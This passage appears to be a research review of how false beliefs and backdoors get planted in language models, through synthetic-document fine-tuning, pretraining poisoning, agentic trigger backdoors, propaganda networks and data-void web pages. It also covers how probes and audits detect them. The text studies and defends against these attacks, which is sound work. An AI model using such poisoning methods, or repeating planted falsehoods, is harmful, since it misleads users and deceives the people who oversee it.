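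In debates with a second model, the fine-tuned models often argued back with details from the invented world. When a user pointed to real facts that contradicted the planted claims, the models kept most of those claims, often replying vaguely that the matter required a nuanced understanding.

Evidence from a simulated web search had a much larger effect. The models used the planted claims far less when the search returned a full account of the truth. But the original model accepted a false account from the same search about as readily, even though the account contradicted what it had learned. The models therefore probably recovered because they tend to follow documents in the prompt, which corrects a planted falsehood only if those documents are accurate.

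Greater capability did not make the claims harder to plant. Among models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones adopted the false claims at least as much as smaller ones. GPT-4.1, the most capable model tested, adopted them especially strongly. This counts against the idea that stronger models resist planting because they have better knowledge and introspection. However, all these models date from 2025 or earlier, and size is only a rough measure of metacognitive accuracy.

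A planted belief can still have limited influence on later training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapts the same tests to beliefs about reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training tasks to get a high score. It reports that planting these beliefs did not stop later training on reward hacking from causing wider misbehaviour.

### Recognising a fake document without discounting it

A model could resist planted facts by recognising fake documents and learning less from them. Before fine-tuning a Llama model, Slocum and colleagues asked it to rate how machine-written the training documents looked, using 40 documents per claim. For most claims, it rated them as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that opened with a warning. Fine-tuning still changed its answers.

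This is some of the study's strongest evidence that self-knowledge does not protect a model. The model could judge the quality of its source when asked, but training did not use that judgement. Planting the claims also changed how the models judged documents. The fine-tuned models rated documents about their planted claims as more realistic than the original model did, and they rated documents about some of the plausible ones as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

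Explicit warnings were little more effective. In one experiment, every document began with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another, the warning also listed which parts were false. Both warnings made the models less likely to adopt egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When asked directly, the models easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy.

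Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, found that fine-tuning on documents that flag a claim as false can make models believe the claim. This happened in every model they tested, including Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Models also came to believe claims that were labelled as fiction.

The training objective helps explain these results, because training makes the words of a document more likely whether or not a warning precedes them. Nothing in the procedure reduces the change to the model when it distrusts the document. The model could fit the training data just as well by learning to expect the claim only after a warning. Mayne and colleagues argue that models can learn solutions that include the negation, but that these are unstable under further training because models are biased towards representing the claims as true.

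The apparent credibility of a document's sources also mattered little. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the invented people and institutions with famous real ones, or removed them, the models adopted the false claims about equally often. Consistency and direct support for the claim mattered much more. This result fits the earlier argument that ordinary training does not particularly encourage a model to weigh a claim by its source.

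Teaching the model about the method beforehand didn't protect it either. The researchers trained it on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about synthetic document fine-tuning before planting the false claims, and it adopted them as strongly as it did without that training.

The claims did not take hold in one setup, where the researchers trained a model on conversations whose system prompt described the facts as false and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model role-plays without changing its normal answers. Someone planting misinformation would have no reason to include such an instruction.

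Ordinary pretraining may work differently from fine-tuning. A participant in an online discussion of *Negation Neglect* pointed out that implausible claims are hard to plant by fine-tuning, yet models firmly believe many true events that would have seemed implausible beforehand.

### What a probe can read and what the model uses

Slocum and colleagues tested whether planted claims could be told apart from true ones inside the model. Their standard truth probe, which they trained on 200 statements about unrelated topics, classed most planted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. The egregious claims were the main exception.

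A probe trained on ordinary statements could miss a signal found only in planted claims. The researchers therefore built a stricter test, called adversarial probing. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics they had not planted. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. They included planted true claims so that the probe could not succeed merely by recognising recent training material.

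This probe identified most of the planted falsehoods. It missed all the planted events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five before it. The probe found no general direction in the activations that separated these claims from truths. They are also the most plausible claims, so the activations lacked this signal where a model would have had the least other reason for doubt.

Even where the mark exists, it may not mean that the model disbelieves the claim. When the researchers broke the probe's direction down into interpretable features, some responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, some to hypothetical scenarios, and some to things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" much more often than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have partly detected that a claim was presented as unusual.

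#### Why a readable signal can go unused

A linear probe multiplies each number in the model's activations by a weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the probe's weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researcher chooses w using labelled examples. The model has no access to those labels, and its later layers apply their own weights to h.

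A hypothetical model's activations contain just two numbers, one for how strongly a claim counts as true and one for how surprising it sounded in training. An ordinary truth gives (0.9, 0.1) and a planted falsehood gives (0.9, 0.8). A probe that subtracts the second number from the first gets 0.8 for the truth and 0.1 for the falsehood, so it can separate them. But if the model's later layers use only the first number to choose an answer, the model affirms both claims equally.

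To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's answer changes. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, an online study, cites earlier work in which shifting a model's activations along a general truth direction changed how it judged statements. This shows that models can use such a direction, but not that they use whatever additional signal an adversarial probe detects in planted claims.

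Sutradhar and Roger's count of words for falsehood in the model's middle layers is a more specific signal. Just after a false fact in the prompt, the original Qwen3-8B's ten most likely words included an average of 0.534 words for falsehood, compared with 0.007 after a true fact. In a model fine-tuned on a single false fact, the average after that fact was only 0.006, so by this measure planting had removed the internal sign of falsehood altogether. The adversarial probe could still find differences in planted claims because it searched for any useful direction, even one that had little to do with words for falsehood.

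They also tested whether the signal predicts behaviour, using the model they had trained to act on any false fact placed in a labelled slot in its prompt. This model kept the false fact through two rebuttals in 47% of conversations. The internal signal predicted which of the 80 facts it would keep no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.47. This may partly be because words for falsehood appeared so rarely that there was little variation to predict from. After reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without naming the prompt, the AUROC rose to 0.79. How well the signal predicts behaviour can therefore differ between versions of the same model.

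#### Asking for the planted fact

If a model could report its own planted belief, users could at least be warned. Slocum and colleagues told models they had recently been trained on false information and asked what it was. Models trained without the tag or the ordinary web pages sometimes named the right topic, but they did so about as often when told the information was true. Training had made the topic prominent, but the models showed no sign of recognising the information as false.

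With the tag and the web pages, the models almost completely lost this ability when limited to a single answer, though a second model could sometimes help them find the topic over several turns. Asking whether they had any surprising beliefs also often worked, probably because the training documents described the claims as surprising. A model can therefore report some trace of its training without being able to use it to correct itself.

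### Whether prior confidence protects

Plausible claims were easier to plant, which suggests that strong prior knowledge offers some protection. To test this, Slocum and colleagues gave the original model multiple-choice questions about each of the 24 claims and measured the probability it assigned to the false option. The lower that probability was, the less the fine-tuned model adopted the claim. These probabilities accounted for around 60% of the variation between claims on most of their tests.

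The model's stated judgement was less useful. Its ratings of each claim, from 1 (impossible) to 10 (true), only weakly predicted the results.

The experiment compares claims within one model, so it can't show that a model with better self-knowledge resists more than one with worse self-knowledge. As in the experiments with false documents, related knowledge could explain the resistance even if confidence plays no part. The targets were also all false, so the experiment doesn't test how the model responds to valid corrections.

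#### A study that found the opposite

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports that extreme beliefs moved the most. It covers two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and three false claims from the egregious class, about baking cakes, a newly discovered dwarf planet, and mathematical results that depend on location. A probe estimated the probability that each statement was true. Its weights were the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.

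For each claim, the author had a language model write 20 statements that the claim would make more likely, 20 negations of them and 20 unrelated control statements. The probabilities of the related statements rose most when they started low, and those of the negations fell most when they started high. The rank correlation between initial probability and change averaged −0.67 for the related statements and −0.39 for the negations.

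Part of this pattern would appear even if starting probability had no influence. A statement at 0.95 can rise by at most 0.05, while one at 0.05 can rise by 0.95. Extreme readings are also more likely to contain a large measurement error, so they tend to move towards the middle when someone measures them again. This is regression to the mean. If the readings before and after training have the same spread and a correlation r with each other, the ordinary correlation between the first reading and the change is

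−√((1 − r) / 2)

This gives −0.22 for r = 0.9, −0.39 for r = 0.7, and −0.67 for r = 0.1. The comparison is only approximate because the study reports rank correlations. Still, one should expect a negative correlation whenever the two sets of readings agree imperfectly, whether noise or real learning causes the disagreement.

Regression to the mean alone seems unlikely to explain the result. If measurement error were the whole explanation, extreme readings for the control statements should also have moved towards the middle, but they showed no systematic trend. In a further check on the 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on neutral dialogue left clearly true statements near 0.9 and clearly false ones near zero. The evidence would be stronger if the study reported a correlation for the control statements and showed that their starting values were as spread out as those of the other statements.

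The effective sample is also smaller than the 360 data points, which come from 20 statements in each of nine sets, measured in two related models. Results for statements about the same claim are probably correlated, so the effect has really been tested on only three claims.

The probabilities for the planted claims themselves help reconcile the study with the results from Slocum and colleagues. The last column compares the odds of each claim before and after training:

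| Model | Claim | Before | After | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Cakes | 0.27 | 0.80 | × 11 |
| 3B | Mathematics | 0.68 | 0.89 | × 4 |
| 3B | Dwarf planet | 0.94 | 0.99 | × 6 |
| 8B | Cakes | 0.09 | 0.47 | × 9 |
| 8B | Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.94 | × 23 |
| 8B | Dwarf planet | 0.85 | 0.94 | × 3 |

In both models, the claim with the lowest starting probability also ended lowest. A claim can therefore rise a long way because it starts near zero and still be the least successfully planted. Slocum and colleagues looked mainly at where claims ended up, while the online study measured how far they moved. Measured in odds, the claim that changed most started at a probability of 0.40, so whether extreme beliefs move most depends on the scale.

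The probe's readings are also a doubtful measure of confidence. The probe gave the dwarf planet claim a probability of 0.85 or 0.94 before any training on it, although the claim belongs to the egregious class. Such a reading may reflect how plausible a sentence sounds. The author adds that the results may not carry over to larger models, in which earlier research found clearer representations of truth. Readings for unrelated statements also changed more in the smaller of the two models.

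These results suggest that a falsehood is harder to plant when the model initially assigns it a low probability, but that training can still change the model's belief. With enough consistent documents, this happened even for claims to which the models had initially assigned a very low probability.

### Whether planting damages a model's judgement

Planting false facts could also make a model worse at telling true from false in general. The online study tested this with 40 simple statements, such as that the Great Wall of China is in China or that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. The table shows the average probability for the true statements minus the average for the false ones:

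| Fine-tuning data | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| False baking advice | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| False dwarf planet | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| False mathematics | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Dialogues for booking trips | Not tested | 0.88 |
| Ordinary assistant conversations | Not tested | 0.89 |
| Genuine mathematics problems | Not tested | 0.75 |

Every false claim reduced the gap, by an average of 0.08 in the smaller model and 0.15 in the larger one. New probes fitted after training showed the same effect, so an outdated probe direction can't explain the reduction. False statements mostly became more probable in the smaller model, while true statements became less probable in the larger one, falling from 0.90 to as low as 0.70.

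The author attributes the effect to false facts because the two neutral datasets left the gap unchanged. But genuine mathematics problems reduced it by 0.13, nearly as much as the false claims did on average, so a change of subject or style could be enough to reduce the gap. The study lacks the most useful control, which would be synthetic documents of the same kind about true facts. If those left the gap unchanged, falsehood would be a much more convincing explanation.

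#### Real and invented things

Sutradhar and Roger found a clearer form of damage, using a test developed by other researchers. They asked Qwen3-8B whether various things were real or fictional and compared the probabilities of the two words as its next word:

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

The researchers paired each of 24 real things with an invented one of the same type, such as the mineral olivine with the non-existent mineral orrenite. They averaged the results over several wordings and measured separation as the average p for the real things minus the average p for the invented ones.

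| Model | Real things | Invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Fine-tuned on one false fact | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained to accept facts from its prompt | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The middle row averages results from 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a different false fact. These models remained confident that real things were real, but they now gave invented things a 34% chance of being real. Their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same, so an ordinary evaluation could easily miss the change.

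Knowing that one has never heard of something is a basic form of metacognition, and it can protect against false claims that rest on invented people or institutions. One likely cause of the damage is that the synthetic training documents often mention non-existent experts and organisations as if they were real. A model can predict such text better if it treats unfamiliar names as genuine. The damage was smaller for well-known fictional things such as Hogwarts, where the separation fell only from 0.992 to 0.925, because the model could rely on specific knowledge of them.

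The separation score exaggerates the loss of discrimination because it measures the distance between two averages. A model could still rank nearly every real thing above every invented one after that distance had shrunk. The result clearly shows that the probabilities became less accurate for invented things, but not how much discrimination, as measured by AUROC, the model lost.

It also doesn't show that planting a fact always causes this much damage. The model in the last row had learned from documents about far more false facts, but it kept more of the separation. Its training also included true facts and ordinary instructions, so the training mix evidently matters. Neither study ran this test on models trained with the tag and the equal share of web pages that Slocum and colleagues used, which might have reduced the damage.

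Sutradhar and Roger's count of words for falsehood points to a similar loss. A model trained on a single false fact averaged 0.324 such words in its middle layers after false facts that other models had learned but it had not, compared with 0.534 in the original model. It still registered these facts as false, but less strongly. Planting one false fact might therefore make the next one easier to plant, although the experiment did not test this.

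## Experiments that poison pretraining data

Text that an outsider publishes on the web makes up only a tiny share of a model's training data, unlike the documents in fine-tuning experiments. To imitate this, researchers either train a model from scratch on a corpus that includes some poisoned text or continue pretraining an existing model on a mixture they control. Most also train a matching model without the poisoned text for comparison.

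The poisoning rate means different things in different studies. It can be the share of all training tokens, of documents, or of statements about one fact. Suppose a corpus has a billion tokens, 1,000 of them discuss a certain fact, and 500 of those belong to false statements. The rate is 50% of the text about the fact and 0.00005% of all tokens.

### Planted behaviour and planted belief

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents were meant to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. Its success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. The largest models trained on more than 20 times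 as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens.

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor and measured its success by how much the perplexity of the model's text rose after the trigger. They did not plant any factual claim or measure calibration. The models wrote normally without the trigger, so a calibration test on ordinary questions would have detected little.

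Planting a false fact may also take more than 250 documents. Clean text never contains the trigger, so only gibberish follows it, however large the corpus. But genuine pages can contradict a false claim and, by the earlier argument about calibration to poisoned text, the claim becomes less probable as those pages outnumber the poisoned ones.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested four attacks on models with up to 7 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. Three were backdoors, which need a trigger. The fourth, belief manipulation, needed no trigger and used 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, with the poisoned text always supporting the wrong answer. After instruction tuning and safety training, a poisoned model answered that Texas is smaller than California and gave false areas for both states. Across the comparisons,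 the poisoned models still tended to favour the planted answers.

Zhang and colleagues measured this lean by checking whether the model gave a higher probability to a sentence that favoured the planted answer than to one that favoured the alternative. This test ranks the two answers but does not show whether the model's confidence is accurate, and they did not measure calibration. They used about 100 million tokens of poison, roughly 240 times as many as in the 250 documents. They looked for the smallest effective dose only for the gibberish backdoor, so the minimum needed to plant a false belief remains unknown.

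### Preferences planted through public comments

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked whether poison in public comments on web pages could reach a training corpus. In a simulation, they estimated that it could reach 0.13% of the pages in a large web crawl and survive filtering. The comments averaged only about 38 words, so if a page averages 750 words, they would make up about 0.007% of the text.

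To see what such poison does, they trained models from scratch on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then instruction-tuned them on clean data. They scored how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence that favoured the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows the increase over an unpoisoned model of the same size, in percentage points, before and after instruction tuning:

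| Parameters | 0.001% of tokens poisoned | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 | 9.5 → 5.5 | 18.6 → 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 | 16.0 → 5.3 | 20.1 → 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 | 15.1 → 2.9 | 19.6 → 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 | 17.6 → 2.7 | 20.7 → 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 | 18.7 → 3.3 | 19.0 → 2.6 |

At the highest rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after instruction tuning, and the two largest kept less than 15%. But at the lowest rate, the largest model had absorbed almost four times as much of the preference as the smallest before tuning, and the two ended with about the same amount. The differences after tuning are small, and each pair of companies had only 20 test prompts, so the exact order of the models means little.

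Graf and colleagues did not measure calibration, and for many of these preferences they could not have, because there is no correct answer against which to check a model's confidence. The experiment shows how much of the poison survives, but not whether a model could detect it.

### False facts and the missing hesitation

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, planted plainly false claims. They continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on statements about 52 facts, such as whether the capital of France is Paris or Marseille. The poisoning ratio is the share of these statements that were false. The corpus contained only these statements, so the experiment is closer to concentrated fine-tuning than to poisoning a web-sized collection.

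According to the study's abstract, ratios of 50% to 100% flipped over 55% of answers from true to false and left ambiguity nearly unchanged. The detailed results show a weaker effect at the lower end of that range. The models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time at a ratio of 10%, and 27% to 33% of the time at 50%. The share passed 55% only at ratios of 90% and above, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. The share of ambiguous answers mostly stayed between 25% and 35% at all ratios.

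An answer counted as ambiguous if it matched neither the true nor the false version. That category includes badly formatted replies, so it is only a crude sign of uncertainty. Churina and colleagues also measured how strongly the model preferred one version to the other:

preference = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

A related measure, taken on the first token of the answer in the final layer, averaged about −7.3 when all the statements were false, which corresponds to typical odds of about 1,500 to 1 in favour of the false answer. When half the statements were false, the average was about −1.5, or odds of 4.5 to 1. The model's confidence would have given readers no warning when all the statements were false, but asking the same question many times might have revealed some conflict when only half were. The study did not test this or measure calibration.

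The poisoned models showed other signs of a problem. They answered the same questions more ambiguously in Russian than in English, so the false beliefs were less stable outside the language of the poison. Early in training, the models defended their false answers with coherent invented reasons, but later their explanations broke down into repetitive loops. Although the abstract describes overall performance as intact, the models also became much worse at a standard test of common sense, so an ordinary benchmark could have revealed a problem in this experiment.

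### Correct answers that hide a weakened belief

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) examined what a model does with a planted fact after answering a question about it. They further trained eight existing models on false statements about capital cities, and matched copies on true statements. Exposure was again heavy. At the higher dose of 1,000 false statements per fact, the false text made up about 35% of the training tokens for the two smallest models.

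At that dose, the models preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct comparisons. The researchers then used the models in a guessing game. A fixed rule picked one of eight city cards based on the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is among four named cities. The game picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with the falsely trained models than with their matched copies. Direct questions can therefore make a planted belief seem to affect decisions more than it does.

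Testing a model's answers can also miss the damage. At a dose of 500, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so it would have passed the test in those cases. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the pick changed from the true capital to the false one.

The model's probabilities had changed much more than its answers. Tian and Rizoiu measured its preference for the false capital as

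r = exp(L_false) / (exp(L_true) + exp(L_false))

where L is the average log probability per token of each answer. In the cases that passed, the average difference between L_false and L_true went from −18.4 to −0.15. This takes r from about one in 100 million to 46%. In the cases that failed, the difference ended at 0.30, which gives an r of 57%. On average, then, both groups ended close to a tie.

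This result fits the theory well, because the training data had 465 true statements about each targeted fact alongside the 500 false ones, so 52% were false. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, since the model had knowledge from its earlier training. But the result suggests that measuring a model's confidence can reveal poisoning when true and false text are about evenly balanced, even if the model answers correctly.

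To detect poisoning with r, someone would have to know which false answer to compare with the true one. Detection would also become harder as false text came to dominate, because the model would no longer be close to a tie between the two answers. The value of r is not the probability that the model will state the false answer, and the study did not test whether any confidence figure was calibrated.

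Training the poisoned models on the true facts did not always repair their decisions. In one version of the experiment, false statements had replaced the true ones. After the corrective training, these models preferred the true capital in at least 96% of comparisons but won only 10.8% of the games, less than random picks would win. Clean models given the same extra training won 88.4%. In another version, the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, and the corrected models won 82.7%.

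A second experiment used real Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had in fact charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires and taken some form of legal action against 183. The misleading passages made up 1.76% of the text in a short run of continued training. After this training, 15 of the models' 36 answers presented arson arrests as fact, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 repeated the figure of 183, so a check for that number would have missed the other 8. The researchers scored the claims in these answers but not the models' confidence.

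### Medical misinformation

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack that put false medical information into a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a note from a US health agency. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the main result, that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at that poisoning level, and that the models produced more harmful content on medical subjects the attack had not targeted. The 7% is hard to interpret without the error rate of an unpoisoned model.

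According to NYU Langone, where the team's Eric Oermann is a neurosurgeon, common open-source benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. Tian and Rizoiu note that clinicians assessed the harm in the generated passages without knowing which model had written them. The team also built a fact-checker that compares a model's output with an external database of medical relationships, and it caught 91.9% of the malicious content. These accounts mention no measurement of confidence or calibration, so they provide no evidence on whether the models' own uncertainty would have exposed the poison.

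*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) measured confidence under a different kind of poisoning, in which the poison was in documents that a system looked up to answer questions about building rules. The model rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. With clean documents, 91.4% of the answers it rated 5 were correct. With poisoned documents, only 61.6% were correct, and the AUROC of the ratings was 0.489, slightly worse than chance. In the main runs, accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of firmly worded answers fell by only 4.3 points. The model's confidence did not reveal this attack, though the result may not carry over to poison in a model's weights.

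### Whether poisoning weakens as models grow

The pretraining experiments do not compare calibration with resistance to poisoning, and there are problems with both steps of the indirect argument from model size. That argument is that larger models are often better calibrated, so if calibration protects against poisoning, poisoning should have less effect as models grow.

Larger models can be better calibrated without having better self-knowledge. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model and task, regardless of model size. If two models always state 90% confidence, and one is right 50% of the time and the other 80%, the more accurate model has a calibration error of 10 points instead of 40, but neither model's stated confidence distinguishes its right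 answers from its wrong ones.

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) removed differences in accuracy between models by using only questions that three models of different sizes answered identically. Larger models had worse Brier scores on these questions, although such questions tend to be unusually easy or hard. Nakkiran and colleagues found no link between capability and the calibration of short answers in base models. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compared models' uncertainty about each next token with their actual error. Models of all sizes were similarly miscalibrated on ordinary text, and calibration improved with size only on code.

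The evidence on poisoning and size is just as mixed. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent take a harmful action. In its strongest form, the attack's success rate rose from 13% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 93% in one with 4 billion, while benchmark scores showed no sign of it. The experiments also changed the training data in different ways as models grew:

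| Experiment | What happened to the data as models grew | Effect in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish backdoor | More clean text, same number of poisoned documents | About the same |
| Hu and colleagues, agent backdoor | Same amount of clean and poisoned text | Stronger |
| Graf and colleagues, company preferences | More clean text and more poison, at the same rate | Weaker after instruction tuning at the 0.1% rate |
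| Churina and colleagues, false facts | Same training text | Over 55% false in every size at high ratios |
| Tian and Rizoiu, false capitals in the game | Same number of false statements | Weaker among the Qwen2.5 models |

In the experiment on company preferences, the largest model was trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest at each poisoning rate. That extra exposure, the model's size, or both could explain why the poisoning affected it more than the smallest model at the lowest rate.

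Results are also mixed on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoned fine-tuning data. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), a model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of the attacker's intended errors as one with 770 million. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that larger models learned harmful behaviour faster on average, but that the Gemma 2 family probably showed the opposite trend.

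Even the order of two models can depend on the amount of poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, randomly corrupted a share ε of the pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity approximately followed

Δ = C × εᵃ

When Halder and colleagues compared models at a matched stage of training, C and a were both higher in larger models, and both drifted during longer training. To use invented values, a small model might have C = 1 and a = 0.8, and a large one C = 2 and a = 1.2. With 1% of tokens corrupted, perplexity would rise by 2.5% in the small model and 0.8% in the large one. With 30% corrupted, it would rise by 38% in the small model and 47% in the large one. Studies that tested different corruption rates could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether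 size protects a model, and each would be right at the rates it tested. Halder and colleagues measured the general quality of the model's predictions, not belief in any claim, but the same kind of reversal could occur with planted facts.

Even a consistent trend would not isolate the role of metacognition. A larger model tends to memorise rare text after fewer exposures, which should help the poison, while its greater knowledge should hinder it. If D is the difference between a large and a small model in the log odds of giving the false answer, a simple way to divide it up is

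D = memorisation + knowledge + metacognition

An experiment that varies only model size measures D, the sum of the contributions from memorisation, knowledge and metacognition, so it cannot isolate metacognition's contribution. If the poison is weaker in the large model and D is −0.5, memorisation might contribute +2, knowledge −2.5 and metacognition nothing. D would be the same if knowledge contributed only −1.5 and metacognition −1. Metacognition could still contribute −1 if the poison were stronger in the large model and D were +0.5, with memorisation at +3 and knowledge at −1.5.

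## Deployed chatbots and misinformation planted on the web

Outside controlled experiments, nobody knows how much planted text a commercial chatbot was trained on or will find when it searches the web. Researchers can still audit chatbots by asking about planted claims and scoring the answers. None of the audits below measured metacognitive accuracy, so they provide only indirect evidence on whether it protects a model.

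### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin stories in dozens of languages. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the American Sunlight Project. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, cites this figure in a report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The term "LLM grooming" refers to flooding the web with material in the hope that chatbots will absorb it through training or search.

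In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2%, and were inconclusive in 18.2%.

A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. They asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, and got 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) confirmed the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used the link to support the claim.

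How often the chatbots cited the Pravda network depended heavily on the question. Three questions covered well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers cited the network. Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit, and 14 of the 160 answers cited it (9%). The last five used details found only in Pravda stories (one asked whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia), and 20 of the 160 answers cited the network (13%).

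Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would show up across all kinds of questions. They think data voids, topics on which little reliable text exists, are a better explanation. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure claims, and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it. The last criticism seems inconsistent with the breakdown in The Decoder, which lists debunks separately.

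The two explanations are compatible. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill some data voids whether or not it aims at them, and Lawfare, which draws on NewsGuard's audits, also says that disinformation exploits these voids. The disagreement is about how often people ask questions that lead into a void, which neither audit measured. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, come closest, using questions that a program generated from a sample of documented propaganda and news. Across five models, they found much lower rates of propaganda than small studies had suggested, especially for questions that resemble ordinary searches about Ukraine.

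### What counts as a failure

Later audits differ as much in how they score answers as in their results. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, counted citations. Four chatbots answered 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in each of five languages, and 18% of the answers cited a source attributed to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Only two links led to the Pravda network.

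A citation is weak evidence that a model has accepted a claim, since an answer can cite a page to reject it. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) also counts citations, and reports that major AI platforms cite propaganda in most of their answers about international conflicts. That finding can be accurate even if the chatbots rarely repeat a false claim.

The British think tank Demos took 50 claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group and put them to five models in three languages. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 52% of answers rejected the claims in some way, while 16.6% endorsed them or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Most of the rest discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. OpenAI objected that its model in the test had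 since been retired and had never been part of the public ChatGPT.

The most recent test of consumer chatbots produced one of the more favourable results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access two questions about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true. About three quarters of the answers counted as debunks, which meant they challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

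| Audit | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard on the Pravda network, March 2025 | Repeats the false claim | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Confirms the false claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | Cites a source attributed to the Russian state | 18% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Endorses the claim or treats it as legitimate | 16.6% |
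| NPR, July 2026 | Falls short of a full debunk | About 25% |

These figures can't show whether chatbots improved between 2025 and 2026, because the claims, prompts and scoring all changed. Like many of the laboratory studies, the audits of false claims include no surprising but true claims, so a chatbot that answered "no" to all 13 questions from Alyukov and colleagues would have scored perfectly.

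### Data voids

Self-knowledge ought to help most in a data void, where the model has learned nothing about the topic. A model that could detect this would have a reason to decline to answer, or at least to warn that its whole answer comes from one unfamiliar page.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested this on the live web in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They invented 56 harmless claims, such as a reason why small aircraft at an air show are always red, and published one page about each. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers.

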